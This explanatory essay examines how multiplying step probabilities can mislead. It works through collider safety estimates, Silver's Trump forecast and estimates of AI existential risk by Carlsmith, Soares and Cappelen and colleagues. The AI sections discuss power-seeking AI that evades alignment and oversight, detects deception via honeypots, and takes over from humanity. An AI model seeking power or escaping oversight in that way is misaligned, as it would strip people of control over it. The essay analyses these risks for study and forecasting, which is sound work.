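| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 |

The limit on deaths is a value judgment, and proposals differ widely. Kent guesses that most people would refuse an experiment that was certain to kill more than about ten. By that standard even the bound for RHIC is too weak, since 2 in 100 million over ten years, multiplied by 6 billion people, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. Kent calculates that matching British policy on radioactive waste would require a risk far below one in a million billion per year, and lower still if future generations count. Others have proposed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural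 risk of extinction from an asteroid, around one in a billion per year. Kent doubts that an existing danger can justify adding another. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

Ord and colleagues think it would be bold to put P(X given not-A) below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They conclude that the safety report should not be the final word, and that a group with expertise beyond physics should estimate the missing numbers. Their conclusion follows if the people running the experiment have to prove that it is safe, but it doesn't imply that the LHC was too dangerous.

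Even if the safety argument failed, a disaster would still require suitable extra dimensions and black holes that were stable, neutral and fast-growing. If each of the four conditions had a 10% chance given the earlier ones, their combined chance would be one in 10,000, which is low enough to meet the limit of 1,000 deaths but not the limit of ten. However, the reasons for thinking black holes unstable are part of the safety argument, so they can't be given full weight here if that argument has failed.

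### How physicists and lawyers responded

After the dispute over RHIC, physicists at CERN avoided giving probabilities. According to a report cited by Johnson, CERN told its officials to describe the chance of disaster as zero rather than very small. The conclusions also grew stronger as they passed between committees. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", CERN's safety group restated this as "no conceivable danger", and a policy committee called the group's report "proof" of safety.

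Mangano once mentioned in a talk a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes at the LHC. A mistake in the astrophysics is far more likely than that, so the figure can't serve as the risk of running the machine.

John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews "a foregone conclusion" because every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument. Johnson takes this as a sign that the reviewers lacked detachment. Ellis may instead have found the argument convincing, but it had needed corrections to account for slow strangelets and observer selection. Independent reviewers were also hard to find. All five members of the LHC safety group came from CERN's theory division, and CERN says half the world's particle physicists do research there.

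Opponents of the LHC also turned to the courts. American precedents offered judges two different approaches. In a 1946 case about coal mining under a railway, an appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii weighed numerical costs and probabilities and refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner noticed that physicists make this weighing difficult when they concede that their research brings no financial return, because critics then have no benefit to compare with the cost. Johnson wants judges to examine the experts' culture and career interests, and to give more credit to simple safety arguments, since long ones leave more room for bias. The cosmic-ray argument does well by that test in its original form, but less well after the repairs.

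### Years without a disaster

Both colliders went on to run for years without destroying the Earth, which is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Even if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the planet, it would have had a 99.99% chance of running safely. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies, because nobody would have been left to record the other outcome. Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. Johnson reports that on Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole in a world with one extra dimension might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

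Evidence about the individual steps is more useful, because people can observe a step without going through the whole disaster. Jaffe and colleagues could already cite 15 years of unsuccessful searches for strangelets, in ordinary matter and at earlier accelerators. Kent suggested more work of this kind before RHIC ran at full power, with further theory and perhaps small, cautious experiments to test the new physics.

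## Checking whether the steps depend on one another

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a group of mistakes that includes treating the steps of a chain as unrelated. Someone lists several stages that must all happen before an outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. This can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

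### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, editor of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight. In his August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into a free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Six factors of 50% multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance at about 2%. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's figure was still only 12 or 13% in early January 2016.

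By late March Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put his chance of passing the last two at 75%. Silver's original figures implied 25%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure in August might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. He objected to the figures for the last two stages because, if Trump passes the first four, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver believed in August and should have a better than even chance at each remaining stage. Keeping Silver's figures for the first four stages and using 75% for the last two together would have given 4.7%, three times Silver's estimate.

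The 75% is only a rough guide to what Silver should have written. By March, market prices also reflected how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals were left, which Silver could not have inferred from knowing only that Trump had passed four stages. One nomination also does not prove that 2% was a bad estimate, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

### One hidden cause behind several steps

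Suppose a disaster needs five steps, and each looks like an even bet. Multiplying gives 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1%. But suppose the 50% comes from not knowing what kind of world this is. In a fragile world every step has a 90% chance, in a robust world every step has a 10% chance, and the two are equally likely. Then the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

The conditional probabilities rise from step to step, as they did with the two coins, and their product is the same 29.5%.

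| Step | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% |

Most of the change comes after the first step. If a forecaster knows about the problem but adjusts too little, giving the steps probabilities of 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, the product is 9.6%, about a third of the correct answer.

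Yudkowsky thinks even people who understand conditional probability usually adjust their estimates too little. People revise their whole picture of a situation when a surprising event happens, but when they only suppose that it has happened, they tend to change one detail and keep the rest. Silver knew the chain rule, but in August he had to imagine that Trump had already beaten the field, which he had never seen happen.

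### Optional stages and cautious numbers

A chain can also treat an optional stage as compulsory. Silver's endgame was a fight at the party convention, which a candidate can avoid by winning enough delegates beforehand. If a candidate has a 40% chance of skipping a stage and a 50% chance of surviving it otherwise, the chance of getting past it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. Multiplying by 50% instead would make the final answer more than a quarter too low. This calculation only covers ways around one stage, so a route that bypasses the whole chain needs a separate term.

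Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all ten is about 60%. Someone who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 85% for each step gets about 20%. Each error is small, but it multiplies the answer by 0.85/0.95, and ten of them cut it to about a third. Splitting the same event into more steps lowers the answer further, so someone who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding steps.

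Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse. Forecasters learn that events they call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they lower their estimates. That may be sensible for a single forecast, but in a chain the reductions compound. The blogger who made the five-stage AI estimate notes that if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, all five go wrong only 59% of the time. That is correct if 90% is the right figure at every stage after full updating. If the right figure is 98%, the chance of all five going wrong is about 90%.

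### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky concluded that people should stop estimating probabilities this way. Defenders correctly reply that the chain rule is a theorem, so an estimate that applies it to correct numbers can't be fallacious, however many stages it has. Yudkowsky's complaints don't contradict the rule, but he doubts that people can supply the correct numbers. Having stages is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an estimate. Its soundness depends on whether the conditional probabilities are any good.

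Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's set of estimates about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied in a blog post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had stated in a footnote that every figure assumed the earlier obstacles had not occurred. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company are closely linked, so his figure for bankruptcy covered only cases in which society survives. He had also tried to imagine what conditions would be like at the later stages. He thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation that could complete the earlier steps would probably have very cheap computers.

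Kaufman had assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue from freezing are toxic, so he thought one main route was enough. He also denied having looked for a low number, saying he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

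Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to fully absorb that several surprising things have happened, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first version had so many categories labelled "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, which he corrected in a later version.

Kaufman's general case for the method comes from business. Companies estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by splitting the process into steps, estimating the share of people who complete each, and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can observe thousands of visitors and measure what share of those who reached the third step went on to the fourth. That share is a conditional probability, and it already reflects whatever makes some visitors more interested than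 others. No comparable data show what happens after two attempts at aligning AI have failed, so those probabilities have to be judged. The success of sales forecasts therefore supports multiplying the probabilities but offers little reassurance about the judgments.

### The same mistakes can exaggerate a risk

Neglecting dependence makes the estimated chance of completing all the steps too low. When the steps lead to safety, the estimated risk is therefore too high. In Harms's example, to survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, and do the same for every other year. Multiplying these chances as if the years were independent gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of extinction.

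That can be very misleading when the same hidden cause affects every year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it has a 10% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of surviving the first year is exactly 99%. The chance of extinction within a century is about 10%, because humanity would almost certainly not last that long if superintelligence is dangerous. By 2093 humanity would have survived 67 years, which would be strong evidence that superintelligence is harmless. The risk in that year would be about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 in 2026.

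Lists of alternatives produce the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy. Any one item is enough for the outcome, so avoiding extreme figures inflates the total. If a disaster could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the total is 9.6%. If someone gives each way 5% instead, the total is 40%. A hidden cause shared by the alternatives can also make the total misleading. Five alternatives that each look like 50% seem to give a 97% chance that at least one happens. If all five have a 90% chance in one kind of world and a 10% chance in another, and the two kinds are equally likely, the correct figure is 70.5%.

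People seldom write out such a calculation. More often they say that something could go wrong in many ways and leave the listener to infer that the total risk must be high. The listener therefore needs to check whether those ways depend on the same few facts and whether each is as likely as it sounds, just as with an argument that there are many obstacles to disaster.

### Did the blogger update enough?

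The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he published his 2.6%, and answered the objection in advance. He points out that his figures are conditional, and says that Trump's case was different because once Trump had passed three stages, he was very likely to pass the rest. By contrast, the blogger thinks that even if AI systems turn out misaligned and there are no early warnings, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and accept an argument with many doubtful premises as though it had only one.

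Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but he doesn't think it's enough to say that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. He objects to a passage in which the blogger takes "the outside view on each step", relying on general uncertainty about disputed claims instead of the details of the case. By stage 4, the forecaster is supposed to be imagining a specific world in which several surprising things have happened, and a general feeling that the step could go either way ignores them.

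Harms's best evidence is the list of reasons for optimism at stage 3, where researchers must find something that works after ordinary training has failed. The list includes steering the system's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments so that its friendliness generalises. But those are reasons to expect success at stage 2, and researchers reach stage 3 only if these methods were not enough.

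Other items on the list are ways of detecting misalignment, such as reading the system's written reasoning or setting up a honeypot, a staged situation in which the AI believes it can act in the real world. Harms asks how catching a system in a plot would fix it. The discovery might persuade people not to build such systems, or to shut them down, but the estimate already counts those outcomes at stages 1 and 4. He suggests merging stages 2 and 3 into one stage with a 91% chance of success.

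If RLHF is read broadly, as shorthand for all current methods, then these items and even more of the stage 3 list have already failed. The only items left are those that would be new, such as a reliable lie detector for AI or research done by AI systems themselves.

A repeated argument is evidence of poor updating, but it isn't enough to work out the correct number. For that, one can ask what the blogger would have to believe for 70% to be right at stage 3. Suppose there is a 75% chance that what works on today's systems carries over to far more capable ones, and that ordinary training succeeds 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. This gives the blogger's 70% for stage 2. Once ordinary training has failed, the chance that today's methods carry over drops from 75% to 25%. If new methods have the same 90% and 10% chances of success, stage 3 should be 30%. To keep it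 at 70%, the blogger would have to think that new methods work 63% of the time even when the lessons of current systems don't carry over. Someone optimistic about AI-assisted research might think so, but few of the reasons on his list support it.

His general outlook is another common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the safeguards to fail. Suppose he gives their outlook a 10% chance of being right, in which case stages 2 and 3 would each have a 95% chance of failing. If their outlook is wrong, he keeps his own estimate of 30% for each stage. If both stages fail, the chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right rises from 10% to 53%. He should then give their opinion about stages 4 and 5 much more weight, even if he can't tell where his own reasoning went wrong.

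### Experiments on splitting up a judgment

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, tested whether people judge probabilities better by breaking them into parts. In two experiments, graduate business students judged the probable answers to 32 general knowledge questions. They answered some directly. For others, they judged probabilities conditional on a related event, and a formula combined these. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues think this happens because combining several judgments reduces random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, by Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, had already derived the random error of a combined estimate from the properties of its parts.

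Unrelated errors in judgment are less of a problem when a question is split into cases than when it is split into stages whose probabilities are multiplied. If someone estimates an event's probability in each of two equally likely cases, and each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points in an unrelated way, the average is typically off by only 7. But if five factors are each typically off by a tenth of their value, also in unrelated ways, their product is typically off by more than a fifth. Neither method removes a bias that affects every judgment in the same direction.

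MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that estimating a quantity by multiplying factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain values, but not on six others. The risk of AI catastrophe is uncertain, but a probability can't be extreme in the way a count in the millions can. It may also matter who chooses the components. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, compared direct judgments of almanac quantities with judgments built from components, and in one condition the experimenters chose the components. The author of a chain estimate has to find the steps himself, so success with supplied components wouldn't show that his own would work.

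An online essay, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, argues that research of this kind provides little evidence about multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no events. It quotes a review warning that splitting a judgment can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or so numerous that people tire. The later stages of a disaster chain fit that description, since hardly anyone has practice in judging whether governments would ban a technology after two generations of safety methods had failed.

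In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues asked four language models to forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, and tried 37 additions to a plain instruction. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

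Telling the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and asking for a step-by-step rough calculation worsened it by 0.008. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Telling them to reason by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on evidence) worsened it by a statistically significant 0.030. That instruction also moved the average forecast from 13 percentage points away from 50% to 20 points away, so making cautious forecasts more extreme does not by itself improve them.

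In a second study, which added two reasoning models, Schoenegger and colleagues tested an instruction written by expert human forecasters. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event if each were true, and then give a final figure. The instruction worsened the score by 0.023, though in a simpler analysis the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method resembles splitting a question into cases, but it leaves out how likely the related statements are and what follows if they are false. It also gives the model no formula for combining its estimates.

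A later test with stronger models had a better result. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read that work before giving a final probability. The subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with them scored better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. The probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely but were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

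This is weak support for chain estimates, because nobody multiplied the subforecasts. The final model could ignore any that seemed irrelevant or allow for overlap between them. The subquestions also added research, two days more recent than the original, and that alone might explain the gain.

Some automated systems build an independence assumption into their formula. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster that starts with the odds of an event and multiplies them by one factor for each piece of evidence, assuming the pieces are independent once the outcome is fixed. This lets a reader inspect every update. But if the odds start even and five news reports each triple them, the forecast rises to 99.6%, when it should be 75% if all five repeat a single original report.

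### A procedure for checking dependence

The experiments give no general reason to trust or distrust a chain estimate, so its author has to check the particular steps.

1. Look for facts that would change the probability of at least two steps, and choose the one or two that matter most.
2. For each possible answer, judge how likely it is, then judge every step as if that answer were known. Multiply the steps within each case.
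3. Average the products, weighting each by the probability of its case. Averaging the steps first and multiplying afterwards would bring the original mistake back.
4. Judge the probability of the whole outcome in a single question, preferably before seeing the product, and compare.

For the AI estimate, the common cause might again be whether methods that work on today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. The table uses the illustrative figures above and leaves the blogger's other stages unchanged.

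| Chance that the safeguard fails | Methods carry over (75%) | Methods don't carry over (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems never exist | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. Ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3. New methods | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4. Shutdown and ban | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5. AI unable to win | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risk within the case | 0.3% | 23.3% |

The weighted average is 6.0%, more than twice the original 2.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the second column. With these columns, the risk would be 2.6% only if the second case had a 10% chance, but then stage 2 would have an 82% chance of success rather than the 70% the blogger gave it.

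Stage 4 may depend on the same fact. If methods that don't carry over also leave people unable to spot a deceptive system, the chance of a successful shutdown and ban in that case might be 30%, and the total risk would be 10.4%. If the failures are so visible that they frighten governments, that chance might be 80%, and the total risk would be 3.1%. If the author doesn't know which is more likely, that question is worth researching.

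The direct judgment in the last step is a check on the product and shouldn't automatically replace it. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that people often overestimate the chance of several things all happening. In its first experiment, more experience with the separate events made people's estimates track the true values better but didn't reduce the overestimation. If the direct judgment is higher than the product, either could be wrong.

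The gap can still show what to examine. Someone whose direct answer is 10% could reach that figure from the table by raising the chance of the second case from 25% to 42%, which would lower stage 2 from 70% to 56%. If that change seems right, the original stage 2 figure was too optimistic. If it seems absurd, the direct answer may be too high, or it may include dangers, such as deliberate misuse, that the five stages don't cover.

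## Counting steps to disaster or steps to safety

A forecaster can describe the same future as a list of things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen (a disaster list) or a list of things that must all go right for people to stay safe (a safety list). With five independent steps at 50% each, the disaster list gives a 3% risk of disaster and the safety list gives 97%. Someone who is equally unsure about every step can get either answer by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

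Both answers can't be right about the same five steps. Suppose the steps are five safety efforts, each of which succeeds half the time, so that there are 32 equally likely combinations of success and failure. On the disaster list, only the combination with five failures ends badly, while on the safety list, only the combination with five successes ends well. The lists differ on the other 30, in which some efforts succeed and others fail. The disaster list is right if one success is enough to prevent disaster, and the safety list is right if one failure is enough to cause it. If preventing disaster takes at least three successes, neither list is right, and the risk is 50%.

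The wording makes no difference once the forecaster has decided what happens in the mixed cases. "Disaster happens only if all five fail" and "people are safe if at least one succeeds" are the same claim, and consistent probabilities give a 3% risk either way. The risk estimates differ when someone writes a new list with different steps and judges them afresh.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The main historical example of a disaster list comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that seek power over people because power helps them achieve their goals. Carlsmith calls the relevant systems APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and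 their model of the world includes what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
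| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with an impact on the scale of $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%, called it "highly-unstable", and said it covered only one of many worries about AI. The figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for such cases. In May 2022 he wrote in a note added to the report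 that his estimate had risen above 10%.

### Soares's list of requirements

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book behind the running example, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he suspected that the figure was mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. A probability of 50% at each step gives about 1.6% over six steps, as it did for Silver, and 12.5% over three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

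Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his premises positively, as reasons for expecting survival. Soares replied that this doesn't deal with his objection. On the restated list any one item is enough for survival, so middling probabilities for six items give a 98% chance of surviving. He wanted to see a list on which survival needs every item, and offered this one:

- People have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
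- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy technically (75%).
- The research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently (60%).

The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these figures were an example of what a cautious person might write, not his own estimates.

Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether survival really needs all three, and that the chance of this clearly isn't 100%. Humanity might get through with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. How much this matters is easy to calculate. Suppose that meeting all three requirements guarantees survival, and let s be the chance of surviving when at least one is missing. Then

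P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × s

If s is 50%, the risk is 39%. To bring the risk back to 5%, s has to be 93.5%. Someone could accept both Carlsmith's estimate and those three figures, but only by believing that humanity would nearly always survive a shortage of time, a hard alignment problem or a careless research culture.

Carlsmith also replied more generally that arguments have a true degree of "conjunctiveness", which a good formulation brings out without exaggerating. For example, the claim that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them really does require several unlikely things to happen. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that AI of this kind arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail to deal with it. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but he thinks survival is the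 outcome that needs many things to go right.

Carlsmith's estimate mixes the two kinds of step. His premises are close to necessary for the disaster he describes, so multiplying them is legitimate, but they can still contain hard requirements for safety. To give premise 5 a 40% chance, he has to believe that people would usually contain systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares doubts this. He thinks few systems will be able to do that much damage without being able to kill everyone, so he expects few such warnings. He also expects governments to waste any warnings they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, though he was considering revising premise 5 to link it more closely to premise 4. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 78% would by itself bring his total to 10%.

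### Lifland's objection about safe states

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, objected that it focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compared this with strategy board games, where players aim for positions from which they are confident of winning.

His main worry was about the number of developers. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one AI system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would take over. Safety requires that nobody deploy such a system. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does is 65%, but a reader who pictures a single developer may estimate it at 10%.

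Carlsmith replied that asking about good final outcomes would bring in too many other subjects, including human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important, and that the report could have emphasised it more. Lifland answered that one can leave out those subjects and still ask which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

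Premise 4 is that "some" deployed systems seek power, so it already covers every developer. Lifland's objection is therefore about what readers imagine when they estimate its probability. A safety list would help, because it would make "every developer" an explicit requirement.

### How much of the disagreement was about structure

Carlsmith's reviewers published their own figures for the premises, along with an overall estimate that didn't have to equal the product of those figures. Six of the sets below show the range. They come from Carlsmith, Lifland, David Thorstad, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo.

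| Reviewer | Premises 1 to 6 (%) | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |

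Nine reviewers gave a figure for all six premises, and for eight of them the overall estimate is within a percentage point of the product of those figures, so most of the spread in the estimates comes from the values given to the premises. Lifland's result is nearly six times Carlsmith's although they agree about premise 1, and most of that difference comes from premises 3 and 5. Kokotajlo's product of 44% is evidence against the idea that six steps force everyone towards a low number.

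Structure still made a difference for the most worried reviewers. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 percentage points above the product of his premise probabilities, and his review raised the multiple-stage fallacy. Lifland put the chance of any catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%, five to ten points above the figure he got from the premises.

Soares is the most useful case because he gave probabilities for two versions of the same argument. For the three premises of the shorter version, in Carlsmith's appendix, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six premises of the longer version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The whole gap comes from two small inconsistencies. Premises 2 and 3 of the longer version cover roughly the same ground as the shorter version's second premise, but their combined probability is 90% rather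 than 95%. Premises 4 to 6 correspond to the shorter version's last premise, but their combined probability is about 90%, again rather than 95%. Soares thought even 77% was too low, partly because he expected that thinking more carefully about the later steps would raise his figures.

The close match between products and overall estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were filling in Carlsmith's list and many may have multiplied their answers to get their overall estimates. Their figures can't show what they would have estimated if they had started with a safety list.

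### AI survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
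- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

Any one of these safeguards is enough for safety, so disaster requires all of them to fail. Despite the title, this is therefore a list of steps to disaster, and the arithmetic is the same as for the blogger's five stages. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary people, using each person's estimates of the chance that a safeguard succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

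| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper contains two slips. It says that success chances between 5% and 25% give a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%. It also says the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio of their estimates for destruction. Their estimates for survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.

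Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then keeping the risk below 5% requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They think their objections to each story make such confidence unreasonable. The argument is useful against someone who dismisses the risk without saying how humanity would survive. But the 80% is also a judgment, and someone who gave the plateaus 95% would put the risk at 5% or below before considering alignment or oversight.

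The important difference from Carlsmith's list is in how the calculation counts futures that nobody has described. Carlsmith's counts a future as survival if it breaks any of his premises, while Cappelen and colleagues' counts a future as destruction if it fits none of the four survival stories. Leonard Dung concludes in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that stories of destruction give a lower bound on the risk and survival stories an upper bound.

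Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as an unusual case of oversight. Dung replies that whether a category technically includes a scenario doesn't matter if the forecaster wasn't thinking of that scenario when choosing the number.

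In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth story and accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. With a 10% chance of success, the fifth story would lower the pessimist's risk from 65.6% to 59%. They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare their method with listing the reasons a friend might miss a party. The list will never be complete, but a reason missing from it is unlikely to be what keeps the friend away. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a species live alongside superhuman AI.

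Other critics questioned the numbers and the definitions. Rory Svarc argued that AI systems with conflicting goals need not destroy humanity, since countries have conflicting goals and usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues answered that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligent AI. Kate Vredenburgh pointed out that humanity might survive with a very low standard of living for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of existential risk had left this out.

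### Building both lists from the same beliefs

Dung suggests using the two bounds to test each other. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% conflict in this way, so nobody can accept both sets of figures for the same event. But first one has to check that the event is the same. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, which should make their risk higher. They also don't count it as destruction if AI takes political control but leaves people free in their personal lives, whereas Carlsmith might. Each figure is a bound only if the probabilities of the listed steps are right.

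One person can avoid the mismatch by writing both lists for the same event. The blogger's disaster list gives 2.6%. Suppose he then asks what must go right once AI systems capable of seizing power exist, and writes down three requirements:

1. Some alignment method works (91%, from his own stages 2 and 3).
2. Every developer able to build such systems uses it (80%).
3. Developers keep using it for as long as such systems exist (90%).

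The last two figures are illustrative. The product is 65.5%, so there is a 34.5% chance that at least one requirement fails. Multiplying that 34.5% by his 90% chance that such systems ever exist gives a 31% risk, twelve times his original estimate.

Part of the gap comes from the mixed cases, because the safety list counts any missed requirement as a disaster. If the blogger's stages 4 and 5 (a shutdown and ban, and AI being unable to win) are restored, a failure of alignment has a 32% chance of ending in disaster, and the overall risk falls to 9.9%.

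The rest of the gap comes from the chance that alignment fails, which is 9% in the disaster list and 34.5% in the safety list. Both lists use 91% for a method that works, so the difference comes entirely from the safety list's two requirements about developers. If the blogger meant his 91% to include lasting use by everyone, the safety list counts those requirements twice, and both lists should give 2.6%. If he was picturing a typical developer, the disaster list leaves those requirements out, and both should give 9.9%.

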